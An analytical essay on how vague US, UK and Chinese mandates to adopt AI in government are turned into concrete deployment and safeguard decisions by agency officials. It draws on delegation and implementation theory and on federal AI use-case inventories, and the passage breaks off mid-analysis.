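# How vague political mandates turn into AI deployment decisions inside bureaucracies

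## AI mandates and the offices that carry them out

Since the start of 2025, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and China have all pressed their own agencies to use more artificial intelligence, and to do so quickly. Such an order, called a mandate, comes from a president, a minister or a cabinet. It tends to be clear about direction (adopt AI, remove obstacles, move fast) and much less clear about what an engineer or a caseworker would need to know, such as which tasks to use AI for, which tests to run and how many errors to accept. A mandate's ambiguity is the degree to which its goals, or the means of reaching them, are open to different readings. Someone has to choose one reading before a system can run, usually an official far below the person who gave the order.

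Suppose a president orders a benefits agency to speed up disability claims with AI. Implementation is everything officials then do to carry out the order, such as picking a product, writing a contract, testing the software and training caseworkers. Discretion is each official's freedom to choose among lawful actions. One manager might use the software to sort incoming mail and another to rank claims by likely merit. Both would have obeyed the order, but a mistake in ranking claims would harm claimants far more. Accountability means that someone must explain their conduct to people who can question them, judge the answer and impose a sanction. A caseworker is accountable to a supervisor, and an agency head to the legislature. Accountability works only if the people asking the questions can find the person who made the choice.

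### Two American orders

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sent the Pentagon's leadership a six-page AI strategy with specific deadlines (Department of War, 2026). The newest commercial models must reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made that speed a primary criterion for future purchases. Seven showcase projects must each give a first demonstration within six months and report monthly on measures that include "deployment velocity". One of the seven, GenAI.mil, is a platform meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the effort, has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

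In the memo, Hegseth comes closest to stating what risk is acceptable when he gives the instruction to treat the dangers of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and a reader could also take it to mean agreement among Pentagon offices. The public text contains no error rate, no test that a model must pass, and no circumstance in which a unit should hold one back. It mentions test and evaluation only as one of the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers", and a new Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth did order benchmarks within 90 days, but only for model objectivity, by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning. Vendors must accept "any lawful use" of what they sell. Safety thresholds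 may exist elsewhere, since the memo has a classified annex and the department has a separate directive on autonomous weapons.

The civilian counterpart is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. In it, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and remove unnecessary requirements. He also set conditions for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and making decisions on benefits.

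For a high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment
- monitor performance afterwards
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. However, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a practice in writing if the officer finds that meeting it would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the same officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies need not follow the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

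Vought required agencies to test their systems but set no performance standard for them to meet. Training must be "sufficient" and oversight "suitable", and an agency must have a plan to switch off a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", which the agency defines for itself. He also did not name the tasks for which agencies should adopt AI. Each large agency had 180 days to write its own strategy. The seven practices apply only to high-impact uses.

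Both memos set precise dates but loose standards for quality, and Hegseth's is the looser of the two. Vought's rules require someone to sign for the risk of each high-impact use, and an investigator can later ask to see the signature. Hegseth demanded "single accountable leaders" for his showcase projects, but they answer for pace and results, and he gave nobody the job of deciding that a model is not ready. Some looseness is unavoidable, because no single error rate would suit both a mail sorter and a targeting aid, and a budget office knows too little about either to set its error rate. The civilian rules also predate the current push for speed, since Vought's guidance resembles the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

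### Later orders, and orders elsewhere

The most important American mandate since then is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It rests on four "pillars": adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar goes beyond anything in Hegseth's memo. Agencies must assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each word. Reliability, for instance, is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Someone still has to decide what the system is required to do and how often it may fall short.

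Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but standard testing methods were not due for 120 days, until 3 October. The policy for governing AI in national security systems was due after 90 days, on 3 September. It should match M-25-21 as far as is "appropriate", which would extend the civilian safeguards to systems that Vought's memorandum leaves out. There is no clear public sign that the policy has appeared.

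*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dismisses the passages on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". The criticism is partly fair, since those passages mostly restate law that already bound the agencies. It applies less well to the assurance pillar, which promises test methods. If those methods are demanding, the June memorandum will have tightened the January one. Until the promised standards exist, officials who deploy a model must set their own.

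Other orders of 2026 bear on parts of the same problem:

- In August the federal personnel office promoted AI in hiring and advised that some uses, such as support for evaluating applicants, probably fall outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).
- In late September Trump directed agencies to bring major public services onto a single AI-based portal, America.gov, as Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) describes.
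- On 29 September he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises. The new term is "super intelligence", and his science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported. Vought's memorandum takes its definition of AI from a statute, so the new name alone should not alter which systems it covers.

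Britain's mandate began as advice, which the government then adopted. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 for ministers, and it contains 50 recommendations. Its method for the public sector is "scan, pilot, scale", which means looking for promising uses, trying them quickly and spreading the ones that work. Clifford set no general threshold for how well a pilot must work before a department spreads it.

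China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set numerical targets for AI adoption in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025. The opinions call for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, across fields that include public governance. The State Council set no comparable target for how well the AI must perform.

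### From the order to the person it affects

Several offices stand between a leader's signature and a decision about somebody's benefits or visa, and each settles a question that the office above it left open. The table lists these offices in the United States, and its right-hand column shows how much the civilian rules help each one.

| Who decides | The question they settle | What Vought's memorandum gives them |
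|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Should agencies use more AI, and how fast? | A presidential order to pursue American AI dominance, which the memorandum carries out |
| Central budget or technology office | Which uses need safeguards, and which safeguards? | The high-impact category and the seven practices |
| Agency head and Chief AI Officer | Where will this agency use AI, who may accept its risks, and who gets a waiver? | Deadlines for a strategy and a compliance plan; two grounds for a waiver |
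| Program office | What exact task will the system do, and how heavily will staff rely on it? | A duty, for high-impact uses, to write down the purpose and expected benefit |
| Contracting officer | What must the vendor deliver, disclose and allow? | Mostly recommendations, such as tracking performance "where practicable" |
| Approving official | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A line for a signature, with no level of risk attached |
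| Front-line worker | Should I follow the output in this case? | Training that is "sufficient and periodic" |
| Affected person | Do I accept the result or contest it? | Human review and an appeal, "when appropriate" |

The Chief AI Officer's role is awkward because the same person must promote AI across the agency and oversee compliance with the rules on its risks. Vought barred the officer from delegating waiver decisions and required the officer to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

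Most other decisions go to lower-level officials. Agency heads must let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, reduce and accept the risks of an AI use, and Vought encouraged them to pick people who are already accountable for the program's results. This makes sense because the manager of a benefits program knows what a wrong denial does to a claimant and will be there when the complaints arrive, but that manager also has the most to gain from launching on time. The main check is a reviewer within the agency who did not help build the system. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive them but need not follow them.

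A system may also need two separate approvals. An authorization to operate is the security approval that a federal information system needs before anyone uses it, and it covers matters such as whether outsiders could break in. It does not replace the step of accepting the risk of an AI use, or the reverse, because a secure system can still give bad advice. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on M-25-21 presents the overall design as a way to avoid "new layers of approvals", with accountability for AI modelled on the existing process for government IT.

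A program office decides in advance what a purpose-built tool will do, such as flag suspicious claims. With a general chatbot, individual employees make that decision. When the Department of War gives three million people access to commercial models, each of them decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Public employees who deal directly with the public and apply policy case by case, whom political scientists call street-level bureaucrats, have always used judgement in applying policy, and with a general-purpose model they also decide which tasks to use it for.

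### How many decisions there are

The best public measure of scale is the use case inventory, the annual list of AI uses that US federal agencies report. A 2020 census found 157 uses. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the three latest releases and counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, a fivefold rise in two years. Each entry describes one use at any stage from planning to retirement, so the totals are not counts of systems in operation.

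The yearly files are also hard to compare. Agencies answered 10 questions per entry in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Entries have no lasting identifier, so Das and colleagues had to match them by title and description. They could link 1,332 of the 2024 entries, about 62 percent, to one in 2025. The rest may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them, so nobody can work out from the files how many of the 2025 entries are new. The number of entries rose 69 percent from 2024 to 2025, which does not match press reports that federal AI use had more than doubled in a year.

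The biggest change for 2025 was that OMB moved common uses of off-the-shelf AI into a separate file, where each agency states once, for each of 20 tasks, whether it uses such products. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, without saying what data it handles or who oversees it. Moving these uses out of the main list should have lowered its total, other things being equal, but the total rose. This suggests that much of the growth is real, although more thorough reporting or splitting uses into more entries could explain part of it. The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventory leaves out the part of the government under the strongest orders to move quickly.

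## Why mandates are left vague and what vagueness does

Haste may explain some of the vagueness in Hegseth's and Vought's orders. For half a century, political scientists have studied why leaders delegate decisions, mostly by looking at legislatures. Their work suggests four other reasons for vagueness: uncertainty about the technology, compromise between factions, avoidance of blame, and a desire to signal speed.

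### Four reasons to leave an order open

Leaders often do not know enough to write a good rule. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) builds on the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in the wrong safeguard and one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Models also improve quickly and unevenly, so an error rate that suits this year's model may not suit its replacement.

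Open wording also lets people who disagree support the same text. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, describes how policy-makers adopt ambiguous policies to appeal to conflicting groups, and sometimes replace contested goals with vague ones. Vought's memorandum has "innovation", "governance" and "public trust" in its title, so officials who want speed and officials who want safeguards can both find their aim in it. It is unknown whether he chose the words for that purpose. Either way, the people who carry out a compromise still have to deal with the disagreement behind it.

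A less flattering motive is avoiding blame. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked why Congress would set up a regulatory agency when it could write a law for the courts to enforce. He collected several possible answers, most of them compatible, without claiming to settle the question. One was that legislators can shift responsibility for unpopular costs to administrators. Other scholars noticed that credit shifts too, so delegating a decision protects a politician only if it shifts more blame than credit. AI adoption meets that condition fairly well. A leader can announce a platform for three million users and take credit the same day, while a wrong decision on someone's benefits surfaces months later in a single office, with one official's signature on it.

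In *The Blame Game*, Hood lists organizational design, alongside spin, as one of the main forms of blame avoidance. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. Leaving a risk threshold to a subordinate would be anticipatory, since the leader arranges the protection before anything goes wrong. Hood also argues that the blame game can help establish who is responsible. For example, an official who expects to be blamed has a good reason to get the order in writing.

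Finally, a leader may mainly want to show people that something is happening. Deadlines work well for this because journalists and rivals can check them, and a leader can set one without knowing how models fail. A testing standard takes months to write and can look like hesitation.

These motives tend to produce different texts. A leader who is only uncertain would probably say who should set the standards for now and when to review them. Hegseth assigned nobody to set the standards, which fits signalling better. Vought at least required someone to sign for each high-impact use, which fits uncertainty better. Leaders can have several motives at once, though, and a text can't prove what its writer wanted.

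### When it pays to let the agency decide

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, treat delegation as a choice between two risks: politicians may get the facts wrong if they write a detailed rule, and an agency may pursue its own aims if they leave the decision to it. They expect legislators to grant discretion up to the point where these risks balance.

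In a simple version of the reasoning, the outcome is x = p + ω, where p is the policy and ω is a condition that nobody can foresee, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The leader wants x to be zero and suffers a loss of x².

- If the leader fixes the policy in advance, the best choice is p = 0. The outcome is then ω, and the average loss is σ².
- If the leader delegates, the agency sees ω before it acts. It wants x to equal b, so it sets p = b − ω. The outcome is b in every case, and the leader loses b².

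The leader therefore does better by delegating when b² is smaller than σ², that is, when the gap between the agency's aims and the leader's is smaller than the typical error in the leader's best guess about the facts.

Suppose an AI tool sorts benefit claims and caseworkers recheck a share of them by hand. The right share is 20 percent if the tool turns out to be good and 40 percent if it is poor, and both are equally likely. The best fixed rule is 30 percent, which misses by 10 points either way, so the leader's loss, the square of the miss, is σ² = 100. The agency will learn how good the tool is, but it wants to save staff time and always sets the share 6 points too low, at 14 or 34 percent. The leader's loss from delegating is then 36, so delegating is better than fixing the rule. If the agency went 12 points too low, the loss would be 144 and the leader would do better to fix the rule.

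The leader can do better than either by delegating with a minimum share. If the agency may choose any share of at least 20 percent, it will choose 20 when the tool is good, which is exactly right, and 34 when the tool is poor. The average loss falls to 18. Such limits are a standard extension of the model, and the textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) presents them as a way to prevent "bureaucratic drift", the gap between the policy a legislature wanted and the one an agency produces.

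Suppose a trial narrows the uncertainty, so that a fixed rule would miss by only 4 points either way. Then σ² is 16, which is less than 36, and the leader should take the decision back. The case for an open order weakens as evidence comes in, so a mandate with no review date may well stay open too long.

The model assumes that the agency finds out how good the tool is. An agency without engineers or test data may not, and then the leader bears both losses, 136 in the example. The model also treats too much checking as exactly as bad as too little, and it counts only the leader's loss, although a claimant suffers most from a wrong denial.

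It also has only one agency. Such models usually imply that a leader should delegate to whoever has the most similar views, but *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* shows that adding layers of officials is enough to undercut this result. In the benefits example, if three offices in a row each trim the recheck share by 4 points, each alone would be worth trusting (a loss of 16), but together they cut 12 points, for a loss of 144.

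Delegating a decision is different from leaving it vague. The leader in the model says clearly who decides, and a real leader could do the same by writing, "The benefits director will set and publish an error limit by June." Uncertainty about AI is a good reason for a leader not to name an error rate, but it doesn't justify failing to say who should.

The law professors David Schoenbrod and Marci Hamilton, who are critics of delegation, argue that Congress avoids accountability when it leaves hard choices to unelected agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran answer that Congress rarely delegates without limits, and that legislators can monitor agencies with little effort by waiting for affected groups to complain, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. They add that a lack of public punishments does not necessarily mean control is weak, because officials who fear punishment may avoid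 doing anything that would bring it on.

That answer is weaker for AI, because fire-alarm oversight depends on someone noticing the problem. A company that loses a contract knows it at once, whereas a claimant may never learn that software ranked her claim. On the other hand, Epstein and O'Halloran were writing about Congress, which has to pass a new law to correct an agency. A minister or a president can rewrite a memo in an afternoon if someone reports the problem.

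### What kind of implementation follows

The delegation model helps explain why leaders leave mandates vague. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), the political scientist Richard Matland argued that the effect of a vague mandate depends on how much the people involved disagree. He proposed this "ambiguity-conflict model" to reconcile two schools. Top-down scholars looked for the clear goals and controls that make agencies comply, while bottom-up scholars such as Michael Lipsky thought that front-line staff largely make policy through their daily choices.

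Matland distinguished ambiguity about a policy's goals from ambiguity about the means of achieving them. In his account, conflict arises when more than one organization sees a policy as relevant to its interests and their views are incompatible. Coleman, Billings and colleagues (2020), in *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation*, point out that a policy with wide political support can still be high in conflict if reaching one of its goals makes another impossible.

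Combining the two dimensions gives four types of implementation. The older examples in the table come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, a review of health research.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | Older example | AI mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Whether the center has the resources | Eradicating smallpox | Giving three million US defense staff access to GenAI.mil |
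| Political | Low | High | Who has more power | Public transit | Making Pentagon vendors accept "any lawful use" |
| Experimental | High | Low | Who takes part, and local conditions | Head Start preschools | Britain's "scan, pilot, scale" |
| Symbolic | High | High | Which local coalition is stronger | Youth employment agencies | The June 2026 memorandum's demand for both speed and assurance |

Where each AI case belongs is a matter of judgement. Access to a platform is easy to count and the department controls the accounts, so the main question is whether it can pay for and run the service. The demand for "any lawful use" is fairly clear, but a vendor with its own limits on use has reason to resist it, and the result depends on how badly each side needs the other. Few people object to trying out AI in British public services, but what counts as success has not been settled, so results should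 differ between departments.

The June memorandum is the hardest to classify. Its goals of speed and assurance conflict wherever testing takes time. Matland's model predicts that an agency with a strong testing office will resolve this conflict differently from one where program managers dominate. Published test methods would reduce the ambiguity and move the memorandum toward the political type. Matland saw ambiguity and conflict as continuous, with no tipping point between types.

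Officials and the people who carry out a policy can also disagree about how clear it is. For *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle (2021) interviewed 56 people about rules for monitoring the safety of medicines. In Kuwait, every official at the national center found the policy clear, but many of the company staff who had to follow it did not. Clear plans, training and regular guidance from decision-makers reduced the ambiguity in Jordan and Oman. *Out of sync*, a study of a hospital funding reform in Ontario, found that 45 people involved in the reform had different ideas of what it was. If AI policy is similar, the people who write a mandate are poor judges of how clear it is.

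Coleman and colleagues report complaints that the model does not explain why implementation happens at all and cannot predict how the people involved will behave. It is more useful for deciding what to look at. In an experimental case, for instance, an auditor who only asks whether everyone complied will learn very little.

### Many agreements and many checks

A program is also less likely to succeed when it depends on a long chain of agreements. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. The program had money and broad support but produced few of the promised jobs. They counted 70 separate agreements that it needed. If each agreement is 99 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance is under 3 percent. O’Toole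 (2004) recounts that they framed their study as a cautionary tale about ambitious public action.

Leaders who want AI quickly can easily conclude from this that they should remove steps, as Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board does. But some of the steps are safety checks, and by the same arithmetic, removing those lets more faults through. Suppose that each check independently has a 20 percent chance of catching a certain fault. Ten checks this weak would still let the fault through only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Three would let it through 51 percent of the time, so removing seven of the ten makes the fault almost five times as likely to reach the public.

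Checks also delay good systems. If each check wrongly blocks a sound system 5 percent of the time, the system passes ten checks 60 percent of the time and three checks 86 percent of the time. To tell whether it has too many approvals, an agency needs to know what each one catches and wrongly blocks, not just how many there are.

Both calculations assume independence, which is often missing. If ten reviewers all rely on the same vendor's test report, they share its gaps, and in the worst case they catch no more than one reviewer would. Ten signatures can also make it harder to say who is responsible for approving the fault, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

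Real officials can also try again. In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen used this point to challenge the gloomy reading of the Oakland figures. If each of 70 agreements is 90 percent likely, the chance of getting them all is about 0.06 percent. Allowing one independent second attempt at each makes each 99 percent likely and raises the chance of getting them all to 49 percent. But second attempts also help faulty systems get approved. If a program office may resubmit an unchanged system once to each of the ten weak checkers, and they review it afresh, the fault gets through 66 percent of the time. A rule against resubmitting a system without fixing it could therefore be worth several extra reviews.

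### How agencies come to define their own duties

Under an open order, the agency being checked usually also decides what the check consists of. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this works in a 1992 study of American civil rights law. Congress banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, and personnel managers spread these from firm to firm. In later work she showed that judges came to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped decide what the law meant.

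Vought's memorandum leaves room for the same thing, since each agency decides what performance is good enough. If an early agency accepts a two-page vendor summary as an adequate test, others can copy it, and within a few years an auditor may treat two pages as the norm. This is a prediction from Edelman's theory, and nobody has yet shown that it has happened with federal AI. The theory suggests that the first few examples matter a lot, because later officials will use them to interpret the memorandum.

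An organization can also comply formally with a mandate without achieving its purpose. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two forms of this, which they called decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not follow it. An agency might require human review of every AI recommendation while its staff approve them all without reading them. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Staff might read every recommendation carefully and still miss the errors because they have no other information to compare it with.

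Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders demand more proof of compliance. An inspector can catch unread reviews by looking at the logs, but only measuring errors would expose reviews that are careful yet useless. An agency could carry out all seven minimum practices and still not know whether any of them made its system safer.

One explanation from organizational research for why officials adopt something they do not believe in is that agencies seek legitimacy by copying what governments and their peers expect of a modern agency. Madan and Ashok (2024), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, tested several such pressures in the Canadian public service with a survey of 272 people and 38 interviews. Only pressure connected with service demands had a significant effect on how beneficial officials thought AI would be. Consultants helped generate all the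 pressures studied. Madan and Ashok measured opinions at an early stage of adoption, so their result does not show that political orders fail to produce AI projects. It hints that an order can change what an agency announces more easily than what its staff think is useful.

### When vagueness helps people learn

There is a serious case for vague orders. If nobody knows the best way to use AI in a tax office, ten offices that each try a different approach will learn more than ten that follow the same bad instruction.

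The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang made the best-known argument of this kind about China's economic reforms. In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), she called the system "directed improvisation". Beijing set broad aims and limits, and local officials worked out how to attract investment with whatever they had. In later work, she sorted central directives into three colors. Grey directives are ambiguous about what is allowed, which encourages officials to experiment. Black directives clearly permit a practice, so officials elsewhere can safely copy it. Red directives clearly forbid a practice, which puts an end to failed experiments. In her account, vague directives worked because clear ones accompanied and often followed them.

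In its "AI Plus" opinions, China's State Council was clear about how widely the new devices and agents should spread, but left open much of what they should do. Ang's evidence may not apply to these opinions, because AI's failures can be harder to see than the results of the policies she studied. When a county attracts factories, both the county and its rivals can see the result, but when a county's AI wrongly turns people away from a clinic, the county may see only shorter queues.

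Even a well-funded experiment can go wrong, as England's Vanguards show. Coleman and colleagues studied these 50 local sites, which tried new ways of joining up health and social care. The sites received about £329 million in direct investment between 2015 and 2018, and a national support program was to cost roughly another £60 million. National leaders said that one size would not fit all and gave few definitions at the start, but they also wanted standard models that the rest of the country could adopt quickly. Solutions that grew out of local relationships were hard to standardize. Coleman and colleagues suggest spreading design principles instead. Britain's "scan, pilot, scale" approach also combines local freedom with rapid spread, so it could run into the same problem.

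A vague order can produce learning only if offices record what they tried and how it turned out, in a form that others can compare. The American inventories do this badly because their entries lack lasting identifiers. Mistakes must also be small enough to undo, which is usually true of a tool that drafts internal summaries but often false of one that helps decide who gets arrested. The people affected by mistakes must have some way to report them. Finally, somebody at the center must eventually clarify what is allowed and what is forbidden.

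Xavier proposes a fixed cycle for that last step, with reviews every three or six months that cover incidents, near misses and changes to the model. Agencies would also agree in advance on which patterns of incidents automatically trigger tighter controls or a suspension. The proposal synthesizes earlier work, and he did not test it. It does address a weakness of open mandates, which is that reopening a question can always be put off.

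### An early American test

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) provides the best early evidence on how US agencies handled open-ended AI mandates, though it is now dated. It covers a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho divided these into 45 requirements, searched public records in late 2022 for signs of each, and could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent. The paper lists 11 as implemented, seven as missed and 26 as unconfirmed, but these total only 44, so the overall figure is more reliable than the breakdown.

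An agency may have met an "unconfirmed" requirement without publishing the work. But many of the requirements were about transparency, and an agency fails those if the public can't see the result. The 2020 order, for example, required agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had not published one.

Some of the findings match the theories above. Agencies had to guess whether they were covered, what counted as AI, and whether an agency with no AI had to say so, and they guessed differently. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, listed 36 uses, largely scientific, while the border agency left out a facial recognition service for which it had already built a public website. The 2019 order also led to a requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans on AI regulation. Only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence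 and colleagues thought likely to be covered had done so, and the Department of Energy's plan complied only in form, with "None" in every section.

But clarity alone was not enough. Under the two executive orders, agencies did better on requirements with a deadline and a specific product, as one would expect if vagueness were the problem. Yet under the AI in Government Act, they missed all four requirements with deadlines, including a plain instruction to the federal personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists. Lawrence and colleagues give more weight to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership than to ambiguity, which they say made things worse. They also allow for other explanations, such as agencies ignoring orders from a president about to leave office, and their data cannot separate these causes.

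After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, several agencies that had published nothing, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or an explanation. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory after the release belong to a group whose finances OMB supervises more closely. The order was no clearer than before, but outsiders had now published a list of the agencies that had not complied.

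## How agencies decide which AI systems need safeguards

Vought's memorandum requires the seven minimum practices only for high-impact AI, though other systems must still comply with privacy, security and civil rights law. Officials in each agency decide which of their own systems are high-impact, and OMB does not have to approve their decisions.

### The test, step by step

An official who classifies a system has four things to work through:

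1. Is the use on Vought's list of 15 kinds that agencies must presume high-impact? It covers, for example, risk assessments of visa applicants, fraud detection in benefits, and the screening of job applicants. A use that is missing from the list may still qualify.
2. Does the system's output serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action?
3. Does that decision or action have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something that the memorandum protects? Vought named six areas: civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and similar goods; access to critical government services; health and safety; infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets.
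4. If the use is on the list but does not meet the definition, will an official overrule the presumption? "An appropriate agency official" may do so by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

Most disputes are about the second step. Vought did not define "principal basis", and neither did the Biden administration, which used the same phrase in its 2024 rules. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, published in early 2025, argues that an output is "a principal basis" for a decision if it is an important factor. The word "a" supports this reading, since it allows for several principal bases. But many agencies have treated a system as exempt unless it more or less makes the decision.

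Vought gave some support to each side. He wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't exempt a system just by having a person approve its output. But he added in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a listed area without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The opening of his list is also circular. It presumes that a use is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 areas. On a literal reading, officials must settle the hardest question, whether the AI is a principal basis, before the presumption applies, although a presumption normally helps when the answer is unclear. The 2024 rules were broader, covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)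 contrasts that phrase with the new wording.

Vought did not specify how senior an official must be to overrule the presumption. The Chief AI Officer receives the notice and can reverse the decision at any time, but does not have to approve it. Waiving even one of the seven practices, however, requires the officer's own decision and a risk assessment of the particular system. Reclassifying a system, which removes all seven practices, is therefore easier than waiving one.

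Reclassifying a system as not high-impact also shortens its public record. In the annual inventory, agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Federal agencies rated 445 uses high-impact in the 2025 inventory, about 12 percent of the total. In 2024 they had placed 351 uses, or about 16 percent, in two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The share fell partly because of NASA. As FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports, NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began to include research projects, and it rated only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent, so NASA accounts for more than a third of the drop.

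The differences between agencies are much larger, as these figures from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* show.

| Agency | Share of 2025 uses rated high-impact |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |
| NASA | Under 1% (1 of 425) |

Some of this reflects what the agencies do. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact tools include some that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA explained that most of its AI is still in research. Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop's questions. It has fewer clinical uses than Veterans Affairs, but Brookings counted 89 uses there that support health and medical services. The department's two high-impact tools instead check people's identities, and according to the inventory, neither was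 in operation.

The department rated four uses rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, and none has the high-impact label now. One is a Palantir system that the Office of Refugee Resettlement uses to extract information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department presumed that it was high-impact and then exempted it as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points". An extraction error could make it harder to find a child's parents, even if that description is fair.

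A second system dealt with reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. In 2024 the department wrote that the AI would recommend which reports staff should read first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry with a new name and no mention of priorities, and the department exempted it too. The lower rating makes sense if the AI no longer ranks the reports, but the inventory doesn't show whether the system changed or only its description. If only the description changed, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards.

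A third tool, still in development, would make a "first cut at scoring" scholarship applicants' essays. The department did not even list it as presumed high-impact.

Homeland Security used the exemption much more often. Among its active uses in January 2026, officials rated 51 high-impact and 108 not high-impact, and exempted another 46 that they had presumed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). They had exempted nearly half of the 97 uses rated or presumed high-impact. Even in law enforcement, which has its own long entry on Vought's list, only 35 of the department's 86 uses were high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

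One of the 46 is ELITE, another Palantir tool, which helps deportation officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extract information from warrants and criminal records. The department's reason was that ELITE produces only "normalized address data", which is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. An address does not justify an arrest, but officers use it to decide which home to visit, and a wrong address would affect the people there whatever the legal basis for the visit.

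This reading of the test predates the current rules. In its first inventory under the 2024 memorandum, Homeland Security presumed that every immigration use of AI affected people's rights, then withdrew that rating from many of them, according to Just Security. One was a system that detects people crossing the border so that agents can be sent to find and detain them. The department left it out because an agent looks at the output before acting.

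### Following the same systems for a year

The share of high-impact uses can't show whether agencies changed their minds about particular systems, because the mix of systems changes every year. Das and colleagues therefore traced individual systems from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one. They first paired entries from the same agency if the titles were identical or if one long title began with the other, which gave 1,162 pairs. For the remaining entries, they scored every possible pair within an agency for similarity:

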